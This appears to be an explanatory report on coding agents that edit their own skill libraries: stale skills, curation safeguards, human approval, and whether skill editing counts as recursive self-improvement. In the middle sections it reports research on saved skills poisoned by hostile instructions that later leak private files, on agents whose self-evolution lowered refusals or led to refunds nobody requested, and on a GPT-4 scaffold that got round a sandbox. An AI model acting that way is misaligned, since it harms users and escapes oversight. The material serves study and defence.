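Huang and colleagues then used a language model to label the changes in 5,628 actively maintained skills. About half aimed to improve a skill that already worked, usually by filling in missing details or making it easier for an agent to find. Adding knowledge accounted for 9.0% of changes, refining a workflow for 8.5%, and simplification for 13.1%, so developers do trim their skills. But only 2.4% of changes reorganised a skill's structure. Developers who only add and trim can leave overlapping skills in place for a long time. The model's labels for kinds of change matched human labels about 82% of the time, so small differences between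 categories mean little.

Changes meant to improve security often had no measurable effect. The researchers used two automatic scanners, made by Cisco and Snyk, to count high or critical risks before and after each of 876 such commits.

| Scanner | Fewer risks | No change | More risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | 15.2% | 72.3% | 12.5% |
| Snyk | 10.8% | 81.8% | 7.3% |

Some edits in the unchanged group may still be useful, because scanners miss some risks and a skill with no such findings before the commit could not improve on this measure. Still, the scan results don't support the assumption that an edit described as a security fix makes a skill safer.

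### Instructions that go stale

A skill can also become wrong without being edited, for example when a project renames a command or moves a folder and the old instruction stays in the library. A person reading an outdated guide may notice the mismatch and work around it, but an agent may just run the old command.

*From Registry to Repository* (Gao, Baltes and colleagues, 2026) traced 2,462 software-engineering skills that developers had copied from a public registry into their own projects. Developers never changed 53% of the copies. For 40.2% of those unchanged copies, the registry version later changed but the copy did not. Copying protects a project from unwanted changes in the registry, but it also means the project doesn't automatically get the skill author's corrections.

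Fan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation*, examined 49 real skills and found at least one outdated assumption in 22. They also built SkillGuard, a monitor that lists the packages, addresses and settings a skill depends on and checks them against live sources, ignoring values that appear only in comments or examples. SkillGuard flagged 14 skills, including 12 of the 22 with confirmed problems, and missed the other 10.

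A precise warning made stale skills much easier to repair. When Fan and colleagues told a model only that a skill was stale, one round of repair succeeded 10% of the time. When they identified the failed assumption, it succeeded 78% of the time. With a plain description of the change, it succeeded 60% of the time, so most of the gain came from stating what had changed. Their test checked only that the new value had replaced the old one, which does not prove that the repaired skill works.

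Agents often miss obsolete lines when updating skills, even with complete information about what changed. *Repo2Skill-Evo* (Duan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 105 software releases from 57 repositories. The models received a set of skills and the full list of code changes in a release, and were asked to update the skills. Each release made between 5 and 375 lines of the skills obsolete, with a median of 92. The researchers chose releases likely to make skills obsolete, so these figures do not measure how often ordinary releases do.

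The models' F₁ scores, which combine recall (the share of obsolete lines a model changed) with precision (the share of its changes that hit obsolete lines), ranged from 29.9% to 69.7%. GPT-5.4 changed 74.6% of the obsolete lines, but only 55.7% of the lines it changed were obsolete. MiniMax-M2.5 was more selective and changed just 22.6% of the obsolete lines. On the 20 hardest releases, telling the models which files were affected raised the average score only from 32.8% to 45.0%. Newer models would probably do better, but there is likely to remain a trade-off between cautious review, which leaves stale commands in place, and thorough review, which edits valid lines and risks losing expert content through rewriting.

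### What the Hermes Curator protects against

Hermes Agent's session review adds skills to the library, and a weekly process called the Curator tidies it once the agent has been idle for two hours. On a new installation, the Curator does not run until a full week has passed, and a user can ask for a preview that changes nothing.

| Mechanism | What it does | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
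| Usage counts | Record how often the agent views, loads and edits a skill | Guesswork about which skills the agent needs |
| Stale and archived states | Mark unused skills, then move them out of the live library | Crowding by forgotten skills |
| Optional merging | Has a model combine overlapping skills | Near-duplicates and conflicting copies |
| Snapshots | Save the live library before a merging run | A bad merge |
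| Edit ledger | Records who or what changed each file and keeps the old contents | Changes that nobody can trace |
| Single-edit rollback | Restores the files one edit touched | A bad edit that someone has identified |

The Curator marks unused skills as stale and later archives them, both without using a model. By default, a skill becomes stale after 14 days without use and moves to the archive after 30, although another passage of the documentation gives 30 and 90 days. Archiving is reversible. The Curator manages only skills that the background review created or that a user has handed over to it, and it skips any that a user has pinned or that a scheduled job needs.

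How often a skill is used is a poor guide to whether it is correct. If `run-tests` contains the mistaken rule `tests/<name>`, the agent will keep loading the skill and its use count will keep rising. A correct procedure for restoring a lost database may go unused for a year and end up in the archive. The system in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) is much stricter and deletes a skill after five rounds in a row without use. That may suit its libraries, which each serve a single task, but it would be a bad rule for emergency procedures.

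Merging is the only step that directly addresses near-duplicates, and it is off by default because it costs more and makes broad changes. It can also lead a model to rewrite text without new evidence about it. A snapshot helps if someone notices the damage soon enough, but Hermes keeps only two by default. With weekly merging, a user who finds a fault after a month can no longer restore the snapshot taken before the merge that caused it.

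The ledger covers the ordinary edits between those runs. For each edit, it records whether the Curator, the agent or the user made it, along with the files' contents before and after. A user can then undo one edit without restoring the whole library, but this returns the file to how it was before that edit. If the agent made a bad change to `run-tests` on Monday and a good one on Wednesday, undoing Monday's change would remove both, and the user would have to put the good one back. The ledger can also be missing edits, because an edit still goes through if Hermes can't write its entry, and the oldest entries may disappear when the ledger grows past 5 megabytes.

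None of these mechanisms shows that an edit was right. They reduce clutter and make mistakes easier to reverse, but someone still has to find them.

### Changes that outlast the session

Editing a skill has a lasting effect on how the agent behaves, and the agent often makes the edit after its user has stopped watching. A wrong answer in a conversation reaches one user, who may notice it. But if the review of the login-page session saves `tests/<name>`, every later session on the API starts from that mistake, and the person who encounters it may never have seen the original session.

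Text saved in a skill library can come from someone hostile. Agents read web pages, issue comments and files from strangers, any of which can contain instructions meant to misdirect them. Without a skill library, the effect usually ends with the session unless the agent has changed something outside it. But a reviewer can mistake an unsafe step from those instructions for a useful lesson and save it to the library, where a later agent follows it as part of the project's own procedure.

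*Practice Makes Unsafe* tested this route with 525 tasks in 25 series. Each series alternated groups of malicious tasks with groups of related harmless ones, and the system updated its skills after each group. The researchers then cleared everything except the skill library and gave the agent three harmless tasks in a new session. They tested 21 pairings of an agent with a method of updating skills. The four agents, which included Claude Code, Codex and Hermes Agent, all used the same model, MiniMax-M2.7.

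Agents wrote unsafe skills in all 21 combinations, loaded one in the new session in 19, and did harm there in 15. On average, agents did something harmful in 13.1% of the final tasks. The figure fell to 1.5% when harmless tasks replaced the malicious ones, so most of the harm came from what the agents had saved. In one example, a saved setup procedure sent private configuration files to an outside address, although the new request was only for the standard setup.

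These rates don't predict how often this happens in ordinary use, because half of the tasks the agents learned from were malicious and the attacker wrote those tasks directly instead of hiding instructions in a document. The experiment does show that an attacker needs no access to the library, since the agent's own review can write the unsafe text into it.

Safety can also weaken without an attacker, because edits aimed at task success may preserve whatever worked. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent fix ordinary software bugs for three rounds and save strategies from its attempts. They then gave it harmful coding requests. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% before the three rounds to 54.4% afterwards, and the share of requests for which it produced the harmful result rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The agent stored the strategies in a memory rather than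 in skills, and had them in context for every request. A skill loads only for matching tasks, so the effect in a skill library might be smaller.

Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 short histories of past work in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In one kind of case, earlier refunds had earned good ratings, and the agent began offering refunds nobody had requested. In more than 60% of cases, leading 2025 models chose the action with the best past results even though it went against the interests of the user or the company. The researchers designed the histories to encourage this mistake, so the figure measures how easily it can happen, not how common it is.

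Automatic safeguards can reduce the harm, though sometimes the agent also completes fewer harmless tasks. *Practice Makes Unsafe* tested SafeEvolve, a system that removes risky passages from new skills and retires skills linked to harm, on the open-source agent OpenClaw. Harm in the new session fell from 21.3% to 4.0%, but completion of harmless tasks also fell, from 53.3% to 40.7%. A version that protected useful steps had 5.3% harm and 52.0% completion. An existing tool, SecureClaw, had 4.7% harm and 60.0% completion, so reducing harm need not make the agent less useful.

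### How much to approve

A team can have a person approve every edit before it takes effect, as Warp does by requiring a human merge. This gives someone who knows the project a chance to catch both mistaken rules and unsafe steps. The main drawback is the attention this takes. If a team's agents propose 40 edits a week and a careful check takes three minutes, approval takes two hours a week. *SkillLens* (2026) points out that people still have to weigh improvements against regressions between versions, and that diagnosis becomes much less efficient as a library grows. Also, while a correction waits for approval, other sessions may keep hitting the fault it would fix.

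Tired reviewers may also approve too much. In the unprotected OpenClaw runs in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, a judge model scored the unsafe skills 3.9 out of 5 for how legitimate the harmful step would look to a reviewer. A reviewer who only skims the changed lines might miss such a step.

Requiring approval only for certain kinds of edit saves some of that attention. A corrected path in a private skill could take effect at once, while a person would have to approve a new script, a new outside address, broader permissions or the removal of a prohibition. Reviewing these edits would still take some time. In a sample of 256 locally written skills that had changed, Gao and colleagues found changes to hard rules or constraints in about 28%. A program should sort the edits where possible, because an agent that misjudges an edit may also misjudge its category. This approach can miss small edits that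 have large effects. The `tests/<name>` edit, for example, looks like a routine path correction and would probably take effect without approval.

Auditing edits after they take effect causes no delay, and a person can do it when convenient. With a ledger, they can read the week's edits together and notice that three skills now cover the same job. But a bad edit stays in effect until someone finds it. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, agents did harm in 40.7% of the harmless tasks during learning when malicious tasks came early in the series, and in 19.8% when the malicious tasks came late. This is probably partly because an early skill has more time to affect later work. Reviewing only a random tenth of the edits takes less attention, but it will miss any particular bad edit 90% of the time.

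The self-review loop should not be able to edit some files, such as safety rules, the tests that edits must pass, and the settings that decide which edits need approval. File permissions or a server that rejects the change must enforce this, since an agent may not follow a written instruction. This takes little attention day to day, but a person must keep those files current. An agent can also get around the protection by creating a new skill that contradicts a protected one. If the project must never skip its tests, a hook that blocks untested commits is therefore stronger protection than a locked copy of the `run-tests` skill.

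There is a good case for lighter review when mistakes are quick to fix. Many skills are already poorly maintained, and slow approval could leave even more stale commands in place. Suppose a check takes three minutes, one edit in five is wrong, and a wrong edit wastes ten minutes before someone reverts it. Skipping the check wastes an average of two minutes per edit, less than the check takes. If one edit in a thousand also exposed a password and took 80 hours to clean up, the average loss would rise by 4.8 minutes to 6.8, and a check that caught the problem would be worthwhile. Removing the agent's access to passwords would bring the average back to two minutes without anyone reading more edits.

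## Whether editing its own skills counts as self-improvement

When a review loop works as intended, the agent proposes the correct line about `tests/web`, a person or a test accepts it, and later sessions go better. People disagree about whether to call this self-improvement, largely because they mean different things when they say an agent got better.

### Four things that might improve

A claim of improvement can be about the skill text, the agent's performance with that text, the procedure that makes the edits, or the model. Each of these claims needs its own comparison.

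| What may have improved | What to compare | What to hold fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Skill text | Old and new text, judged against the project's facts or an expert's list of requirements | The standard of judgement |
| Performance | Pass rates with the old and new text, on tasks that played no part in the edit | Model, harness and tasks |
| Editing procedure | The gains from skills that the old and new procedures produce | Starting skills, tasks, model and number of attempts |
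| Model | Pass rates with the old and new weights | Harness, files and tasks |

An agent's skills, performance, review procedure and model don't necessarily improve together. In SkillLearnBench, teacher feedback made skills cover more of what the tasks required, but the agent's accuracy was no higher. If reviews with a fixed prompt add one good line a week to the agent's skills, its performance improves over the year, but the reviews themselves get no better. The model doesn't improve either, because editing a skill doesn't change the model's weights.

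In their survey of self-evolving coding agents, Zhou and colleagues set four conditions for using that term. The update must change part of the agent, not just the software the agent is working on; it must come from coding experience; later work must use it; and a comparison must show that the later work improved. Repairing a test suite fails the first condition because it changes only the software, and a skill that no session loads fails the third. The survey also divides an agent into assets (such as skills and memory), architecture and model parameters. Editing a skill changes only the assets.

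None of these conditions requires the editing procedure to improve. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *MetaSkill-Evolve*, proposed a measure for that, which they call meta-productivity:

*P*(*m* | *s*) = E[(1/*K*) Σₖ (*U*(*s*′ₖ) − *U*(*s*))]

- *s* is the current skill, and *U*(*s*) is its expected score on the tasks.
- *m* is the set of instructions that the editing procedure follows.
- *s*′₁ to *s*′_K are the *K* new versions that the procedure makes from *s*.
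- E is the average over repeated use of the procedure.

For example, suppose a skill scores 60% and one procedure turns it into versions that score 66%, 60% and 57%, an average gain of 1 point. Another procedure produces versions that score 63%, 64% and 62%. It is more productive, with an average gain of 3 points. But a loop that tests every version and keeps the best would do better with the first procedure, because its best version scores 66%. The right measure of a procedure therefore depends on the gate that follows it.

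### Older definitions

In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. His definition specifies a level of ability but not a mechanism, and the machine could design successors without editing itself. An agent that adds a line to its `run-tests` skill doesn't have that level of ability and isn't designing a successor.

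Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that can rewrite any of its own code, provided it first proves that the rewrite is useful. It works as follows:

1. The initial program contains a problem solver and a proof searcher. It also contains axioms about the hardware, the program itself, the environment and the goal, which is a mathematical function to maximise.
2. The proof searcher looks for a rewrite together with a proof that making it now leads to a higher expected value of that function than leaving the program as it is.
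3. When it finds such a pair, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace the proof searcher as well.

If the machine leaves its program unchanged, it can keep searching for other rewrites, so the proof also shows that making this rewrite now is better than waiting for another one. But the machine can't make an improvement it is unable to prove, either because its axioms are too weak or because it runs out of time or memory. A skill loop accepts weaker evidence, such as a test score or a user's approval. It can also change much less, since editing a skill such as `run-tests` cannot replace the model that reads it.

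Yudkowsky, in *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2008), separated five levels at which a mind's work can improve:

- The object level is a specific problem, such as building a bridge.
- Knowledge is what the builder knows, such as how gravity works.
- Metaknowledge is knowledge of how to discover things, such as the scientific method.
- The cognitive level is the algorithms that do the thinking, which in people are neural circuitry.
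- The metacognitive level is the process that built those algorithms. For people this was natural selection, and for an AI it is its programmers, at least at first.

Yudkowsky used the word "recursion" for giving an AI the task of redesigning its own cognitive algorithms. For example, an AI asked to write a better algorithm for storing its memories can adopt the result and think with it from then on. He distinguished this from the invention of agriculture or science, which gave people better knowledge but didn't change their brains.

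In a coding agent, the `run-tests` skill is knowledge, and a meta-skill, a skill for improving other skills, is metaknowledge. The cognitive level is mostly in the model's weights. By this standard, an agent that edits its skills is closer to a society that invents science than to a mind that rewrites itself. The match is imperfect because a script in a skill folder can replace some of the model's reasoning, and Yudkowsky acknowledged that such lines blur in an AI.

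Yudkowsky used compound interest to explain why recursion might matter. If the owner of a bond that pays $10 a year spends the interest, the total return grows in a straight line, *y* = *m* · *t*. If the owner buys more bonds with the interest, growth depends on what has already accumulated, so d*y*/d*t* = *m* · *y*, and the total grows exponentially. Yudkowsky did not think equations like these could describe a real self-improving AI.

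Recursion does not guarantee acceleration. An optimising compiler, which translates source code into faster machine code, can compile its own source code. It then runs faster, perhaps by half, but a second pass gains nothing. Eurisko, an early AI program, improved some of its own rules for finding rules and then stalled. LessWrong's *Recursive Self-Improvement* defines the term as improving one's own ability to make self-improvements, which is close to how most researchers use it now. The compiler is a counterexample to its further claim that each step will then yield exponentially more than the last.

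In a later exchange with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky suggested treating recursion as a matter of degree. One could test how much a chip maker's progress depends on its own chips by asking how much that progress would slow if the company had far less computing power. An enormous slowdown would indicate strong feedback, while a small one would mean that most of the progress had another cause. The same test works for an agent whose editing procedure has improved, since an experimenter can restore the old procedure and measure the loss.

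### How developers and researchers use the words now

Nous Research and Warp both use "self-improving" for agents whose skill text changes. Zhang and colleagues describe EvoAgent more cautiously, as "a deliberately bounded form of self-improvement". Its review changes only the user's profile, memory and skills. The weights, the tools and the code that assembles the model's context stay fixed. The system also does not modify its own review prompts or update logic, so its self-improvement is not recursive in the usual sense. Wang and colleagues likewise call any skill editor with a fixed procedure self-improving but not recursively so.

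*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023) describes a scaffold, a program that calls a language model to improve a given piece of code. When the researchers gave the scaffold its own source code, with GPT-4 as the model, it produced better versions of itself. They described the work as inspired by recursive self-improvement but "not completely" an example of it, because the language model stayed the same. By this standard, which is stricter than the one Wang and colleagues use, no skill editor qualifies.

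AI companies often use "self-improvement" in another sense. Willison (2026) defines recursive self-improvement as AI systems helping to train their successors, and notes that OpenAI had begun using the abbreviation "RSI" without explaining it. Der Spiegel (2026) reported Anthropic's view that such systems did not exist yet but could arrive before most institutions were ready. This usage is closer to Good's because the gains go into a new model. A skill library does not train a model, though better skills might help researchers build one.

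### The argument that it is self-improvement

The case for the plain word, without "recursive", has four premises:

1. The deployed agent includes its skill files.
2. The agent changed one of those files.
3. The change raised the agent's performance.
4. An agent that raises its own performance by changing part of itself has improved itself.

If all four hold, the agent has improved itself.

One objection to premise 1 is that skills are equipment. A carpenter with a sharper chisel makes cleaner joints but has not become a better carpenter. A defender can reply that nobody deploys a bare model and that the agent depends on its files. But dependence alone doesn't make something part of the agent, since the agent also depends on the test database, which nobody counts as part of it. A more workable rule is to count whatever the harness loads to guide the agent from one task to the next. By that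 rule, `run-tests` is part of the agent and `packages/web` is not. A skill that forty engineers share through version control is harder to classify, because it is also the project's documentation. The premise is acceptable as long as the person making the claim says that "the agent" includes its files.

Premise 2 gives the agent credit for work it shares with others. A developer wrote the review prompt, the harness started the review, and a user may have supplied the correction and approved the edit. The agent still made the change, just as an author who had an editor still wrote the book. Zhou and colleagues also allow for human feedback and approval. A bigger difficulty is that the reviewer may be a different model from the one that did the work, as in Hermes Agent and SkillOpt. The premise still holds if "the agent" means everything the harness runs, but then the whole system has improved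 itself, and the model that did the work has not rewritten its own instructions.

Premise 3 needs evidence, and it often fails, as it did for the self-generated skills in SkillsBench. With feedback and testing, it can hold. Wang and colleagues started with a hand-written skill for each of three benchmarks and revised it with a fixed procedure, using Gemma-4 31B. Accuracy on new questions rose from 36.1% to 48.9% on OfficeQA and from 29.4% to 37.2% on SealQA. On the simulated household tasks of ALFWorld, the hand-written skill had lowered accuracy, and revising it raised accuracy from 90.4% to 92.3%, the same as with no skill. The agent therefore improved on ALFWorld compared with using the hand-written skill, but not compared with using no skill.

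Whether an edit improves performance also depends on the tasks. With the mistaken rule `tests/<name>`, a team that works mostly on the web package might record better performance even though the agent got worse for its API developers.

Premise 4 may set the bar too low. A web browser that saves a copy of a page so it loads faster next time has changed its own files and improved its performance, but few people would call that self-improvement. Zhou and colleagues' requirement that the update come from experience and feedback would probably exclude the browser, because it does not evaluate how its work went. The requirement would include a spam filter that adjusts itself when users mark messages as junk. That seems right, but it means that self-improvement in this sense is decades old and implies nothing about rapid growth.

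The argument therefore works for any agent that has passed a fair test of premise 3. It shows only that a particular agent, counted together with its files, got better at particular tasks because of edits it made. The premises do not cover the editing procedure or the model, so the argument supports no conclusion about either.

### Four hard cases

Suppose a maintainer reads the login-page transcript and adds the two lines about `tests/web` by hand. The file is identical to the one the agent would have written, so later sessions go equally well. The agent has improved, but this isn't self-improvement because a person made the edit. "Self" therefore describes how the edit came about and adds nothing to its value. Who makes the edits does help predict whether they will continue, because manual edits stop when the maintainer is away. To support a claim of self-improvement, a developer should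 report results over many edits and count how often a person had to step in.

**Another model gets the library.** A company copies its skills into an agent that uses a different model, and the new agent does better from its first session. It has not improved itself either, because it wrote none of the skills. The gain came from the text, which can be moved between agents, much as SkillOpt's spreadsheet skill was moved from one harness to another.

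When a company upgrades its model and keeps the skill library, any improvement in the agent's performance may come entirely from the new model and not from the old edits. The new model may work as well without the skills, or the skills may even make it perform worse. Running the new model with and without the library would show whether the library helps.

**A team updates its wiki.** After a bad week, a software team writes down how to run its tests, and its next release goes more smoothly. All four premises apply to the team if its written procedures count as part of it. Most people would say that the team had improved how it works, but not that its members had become more intelligent. An agent that updates its skill library improves in the same sense.

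The comparison fails if someone deletes the text. The team's members would remember much of what they had written, and writing it might have made them better engineers. An agent whose lessons are all in its library would go back to where it started. Its improvement is therefore easier to undo than a person's, and easier to measure, because an experimenter can remove it completely.

**All the useful content came from a user.** In the login-page session, the user told the agent that the web tests are in `tests/web`. The agent can still be said to have learned, as a student learns from a teacher, although one could say that the user improved the agent and the agent only took notes. The agent also had to choose a skill, find the right step and decide how widely the correction applied, and it could have got that last decision wrong by writing `tests/<name>`.

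A team could measure what the agent contributes here by comparing two versions of the loop, one that uses the agent's edits and one that pastes each user correction into the skill word for word. If both did equally well on later tasks, the agent's review would have added only convenience. Even if the agent's edits did better, the agent could learn such facts only as fast as users supplied them.

### Editing the editor

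Recursive self-improvement requires the improvement procedure itself to get better. Skills offer a simple way to attempt this, because the instructions for editing skills can also be a skill, or "meta-skill". Warp's improver follows a meta-skill. Two systems from 2026 also let an agent revise the meta-skill.

In *MetaSkill-Evolve*, the meta-skill has five files, one for each agent. The agents diagnose a failure, retrieve related past cases, decide how many new versions to make, propose an edit and carry it out. They revise the task skill at every iteration. After every two iterations, they also revise the five files that guide them, using a record of how much the recent edits helped. The agents' roles and working order never change, and Wang and colleagues call the result a "bounded, one-level recursion".

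The full system outscored the one with a fixed procedure by 6.4 points on OfficeQA, 8.1 on SealQA and 1.9 on ALFWorld. Wang and colleagues attribute these gains to the revision of the meta-skill, but the fixed system also could make only one new version at a time and could not draw on other branches of the search. The ALFWorld scores are all consistent with a test set of 52 episodes, which would make the gain there a single episode.

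In the main experiment, Wang and colleagues ran five iterations with two revisions of the meta-skill, and accuracy on OfficeQA was 55.3%. When they ran six iterations with three revisions, accuracy was 48.9%, the same as for the version with a fixed procedure. The two runs also differed in other ways, but such a large difference between similar runs makes the 6.4-point gain hard to rely on.

### Skill∞

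*Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and Wong, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for a recursive step. Its meta agent follows a meta-skill to improve task skills, and uses the same procedure to improve the meta-skill itself. The meta agent has the same model and harness as the agent that does the tasks, so the gains don't come from a stronger model.

One iteration has six steps:

1. The meta agent reads the history of earlier versions and their scores.
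2. It runs the current skill on training tasks and diagnoses the results.
3. It writes one or two new versions. Each comes with a prediction and a statement of what result would prove the prediction wrong.
4. It has the new versions scored on validation tasks.
5. It sends each one to an independent reviewer.
6. It chooses which version to continue from, or stops.

These steps are part of the meta-skill, so the meta agent can rewrite them. *MetaSkill-Evolve*, by contrast, fixes the order of work in the program.

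The score of a task skill *s* on a set of tasks *T* is its average reward:

*S*(*s*; *T*) = (1/|*T*|) Σ_τ (1/*n*) Σⱼ *r*ⱼ(*s*, *τ*)

Here *n* is the number of trials per task, and *r*ⱼ(*s*, *τ*) is the reward on trial *j* of task *τ*. To score a meta-skill *m*, the system gives it a set *Q* of exercises. In each exercise *q*, the meta agent follows *m* to improve a starting skill *s*₀(*q*), and the result is a new skill *s*′(*m*, *q*). The meta score is the average gain:

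*S*(*m*; *Q*) = (1/|*Q*|) Σ_q [*S*(*s*′(*m*, *q*); *T*(*q*)) − *S*(*s*₀(*q*); *T*(*q*))]

Suppose two exercises have starting skills that score 0.1 and 0.3. If the meta agent raises the scores to 0.6 and 0.5, the gains are 0.5 and 0.2, and the meta score is their average, 0.35. Testing a claim about the editing procedure requires comparing meta-skills this way, because each one gets the same starting skills, tasks and number of attempts.

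Two safeguards make the scores more credible. The first is a reviewer that works in a separate context and cannot read the meta agent's reasoning. It rejects versions that make no substantive change, that no agent loaded, or that are unusable as written, since any gain from them would be luck. When the new version is a meta-skill, the reviewer also checks that it still requires an independent review. The second safeguard is that the scoring program is outside the files the meta agent can edit, so a new meta-skill cannot raise its score by changing the test. *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* documents this kind of risk, reporting that GPT-4 circumvented safety measures such as a sandbox while improving its scaffold.

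The meta agent first revised the meta-skill, then used the final version to write skills for 83 SkillsBench tasks, with at most four new versions per skill. GPT-6 Luna in Codex did the tasks, with five trials per task, and had to decide for itself whether to load a skill.

| Skills available to the agent | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5% |
| Self-generated skills | 42.9% |
| Skills from SkillEvolver, which has a fixed meta-skill | 54.5% |
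| Skills made with the starting meta-skill | 55.9% |
| Curated skills | 56.4% |
| Skills made with the improved meta-skill | 60.7% |

The comparison between 55.9% and 60.7% bears on recursion because only the meta-skill differs. This is Yudkowsky's test of putting the old procedure back, and doing so lowers the score by 4.8 points. The other 10.4 points of the gain over having no skill come from a procedure that people wrote, combined with feedback from the tasks. As part of that feedback, the meta agent could read the training tasks' tests and reference solutions, which a reviewer of an ordinary session does not have.

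The 4.8-point difference is 20 of the 415 trials. With the improved meta-skill, the agent passed 24 more trials in media, mathematics and software engineering and 2 more in finance, but 6 fewer in cybersecurity, natural science and industrial systems. If every trial were an independent coin toss, the standard error of the difference would be about 3.4 points, so chance could produce a gap of this size. The real uncertainty may be smaller, because many tasks pass or fail almost every time, or larger, because all five trials of a task use the same skill and the researchers report only one improved meta-skill. One of the exercises used to improve the meta-skill, exporting the parts of a 3D scene, also appears to be among the 83 tasks.

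The meta agent's behaviour also changed, which makes a real effect more likely. With the starting meta-skill, it had twice accepted new versions of the 3D scene skill while the same geometry error remained, and one of those versions had only tied with the version before it. The meta agent traced this to its own rule for choosing between versions and wrote a stricter one, which requires a tied version to show evidence of progress on the failure it was meant to fix. Across the 83 tasks, it then accepted 54% of tied versions, compared with 83% under the old rule. Correcting this weakness in how it judged edits improved the procedure itself.

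Improving the meta-skill took 98 million input tokens, about as many as writing eleven task skills, though most were cached text that costs less to process. Spread over 83 skills, this added less than 15% to the tokens used for each, so even a small lasting gain could justify it. The system also beat curated skills with an older model (66.5% against 61.2%) and in another harness (56.9% against 53.3%). These tests did not include the starting meta-skill, so they do not show how much of the advantage came from improving it.

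Tao and colleagues describe the system as recursively self-improving but state its limits. The model stays fixed, so the system can improve only in ways that skills can express. Both levels need tasks that a program can score. The meta-skill is a set of written instructions, and no software forces the meta agent to follow each step.

### One step or a series

The meta agent could make at most four new versions of the meta-skill. The first raised the meta score from 0.55 to 0.83. The meta agent followed that version when it wrote the second, which tied with it. It accepted the tie because the 3D scene skill had now reached a perfect score. The remaining two versions brought no improvement.

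Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear chain reaction helps explain why one successful round doesn't show how large the total gain could become. Let *g* be the gain from the first round, and suppose each round leads to another gain *k* times as large. If *k* is less than 1, the total approaches *g*/(1 − *k*) after many rounds. With the 4.8 points from Skill∞ and *k* = 0.5, the total would never exceed 9.6 points. With *k* = 0.9, it would approach 48. If *k* is 1 or more, the gains continue until something else stops them. The result of a single round can be used to estimate *g* but not *k*.

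The three later attempts are weak evidence that *k* is low. If rewards on the exercises ran from 0 to 1, the meta score could not exceed 1, so it could rise by at most 0.17 after the first round, less than the first round's gain of 0.28. Harder exercises might have shown further progress.

The experiment also measured how well the new meta-skill improves task skills, not how well it improves meta-skills. A stricter rule about ties, for example, may help an agent write better skills for 3D scenes without helping it find the next flaw in its own procedure. To test this, researchers could use the old and new meta-skills to improve the same starting meta-skill, with the same number of attempts, and compare the results. Gains can compound only if the new meta-skill does better than the old one on this test.

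Longer runs do not necessarily help, either. Wang and colleagues tested runs with three meta-skill revisions each and increased the number of task-skill iterations between revisions. Accuracy on OfficeQA fell from 48.9% after 6 iterations to 41.4% after 12 and 39.8% after 24. They suggest that a meta-skill goes out of date if the agents revise it too rarely. Because the number of revisions stayed the same, the test does not show whether a run with many more revisions would keep benefiting from each one.

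Skill∞ is therefore evidence of one recursive step, in which an agent improved its procedure for improving skills and the better procedure probably produced better skills. Showing that these improvements compound would take several rounds in a row, with new exercises for each and gains that did not shrink. It would also take a control in which the original meta-skill got as many attempts, because some of the gain in any long search comes from trying more often.

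## The difference between refining tools and open-ended growth in ability

Even if improvements to a meta-skill compounded, the agent might only get better at work it already does. Incremental refinement means doing the same kinds of task more reliably or efficiently. For example, a corrected `run-tests` skill saves the agent a failed command. In open-ended growth, an agent keeps gaining new kinds of ability, and the system it started from does not limit how far the gains can go. An agent that began by running tests might learn to find slow database queries, then to redesign the database, and later to do work that nobody on the team had thought of giving it.

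### A definition of open-endedness

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines a system as open-ended for a particular observer if the artifacts it produces are both novel and learnable. Artifacts could be programs, game strategies or new abilities of an agent. The observer sees them in sequence and tries to predict later ones. In the definition, ℓ(*t*, *T*) is the observer's error in predicting artifact *T* after seeing the first *t* artifacts, and E is the average over random outcomes.

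- Novelty: for any *t* and any later artifact *T*, there is a still later artifact *T*′ with E[ℓ(*t*, *T*′)] > E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)]. However much the observer has seen, something harder to predict is still to come.
- Learnability: for any *t* < *t*′ < *T*, E[ℓ(*t*′, *T*)] < E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)]. Seeing more of the earlier artifacts makes artifact *T* easier to predict.

Suppose an observer has seen ten of an agent's abilities and tries to predict later ones. The prediction error might be 3 for the twentieth ability and 5 for the fortieth, which fits novelty. After the observer sees five more abilities, the error for the twentieth might fall to 2, which fits learnability.

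Random static on a television fails the novelty condition, because the observer soon learns how the dots are distributed and later static is no harder to predict. A television that kept switching to unrelated channels would fail the learnability condition, because seeing the earlier channels wouldn't help the observer predict the next one.

A growing list of exceptions in `run-tests` can become more useful, but it isn't open-ended either. Although nobody can guess which folder the next package uses for its tests, the twentieth folder is no harder to guess than the tenth, so the list doesn't become more novel in this sense.

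Whether a system counts as open-ended also depends on how long it is observed. AdA, an agent trained in simulated 3D worlds with 25 billion possible task variants, kept gaining new abilities for about a month of training. The novelty then began to level off because the tasks and the agent's neural network were both limited. Hughes and colleagues therefore call AdA open-ended over a time horizon of about one month. Their definition does not require a system's artifacts to be useful, so a claim of open-ended growth in ability also needs evidence that the agent can do more than before.

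Recursion and open-endedness are separate properties. AlphaGo, which learned the board game Go partly by playing against itself, counts as open-ended in Hughes and colleagues' account because it kept finding strategies that surprised experts and that experts could learn from. But Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hyperagents* that people design the learning algorithm in self-play systems of this kind, and it stays fixed. Tao and colleagues expect a skill optimizer that never improves its own procedure to stagnate eventually. A recursive optimizer, which does improve its own procedure, can stagnate too, like the optimising compiler that gains nothing from compiling itself a second time.

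### Voyager and the choice of new tasks

Voyager, the Minecraft agent from 2023 that saved its successful programs in a code library, also chose its own tasks. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, built it around GPT-4, whose weights stayed fixed. It worked as follows:

1. GPT-4 proposes a task, based on what the agent is carrying, what is nearby and which tasks it has completed or failed. Its standing goal is to discover as many diverse things as possible without attempting anything too hard.
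2. The system retrieves the five most relevant programs from the library, and GPT-4 writes a new program that can call them.
3. The program runs in the game. GPT-4 uses the game's messages and any code errors to revise it.
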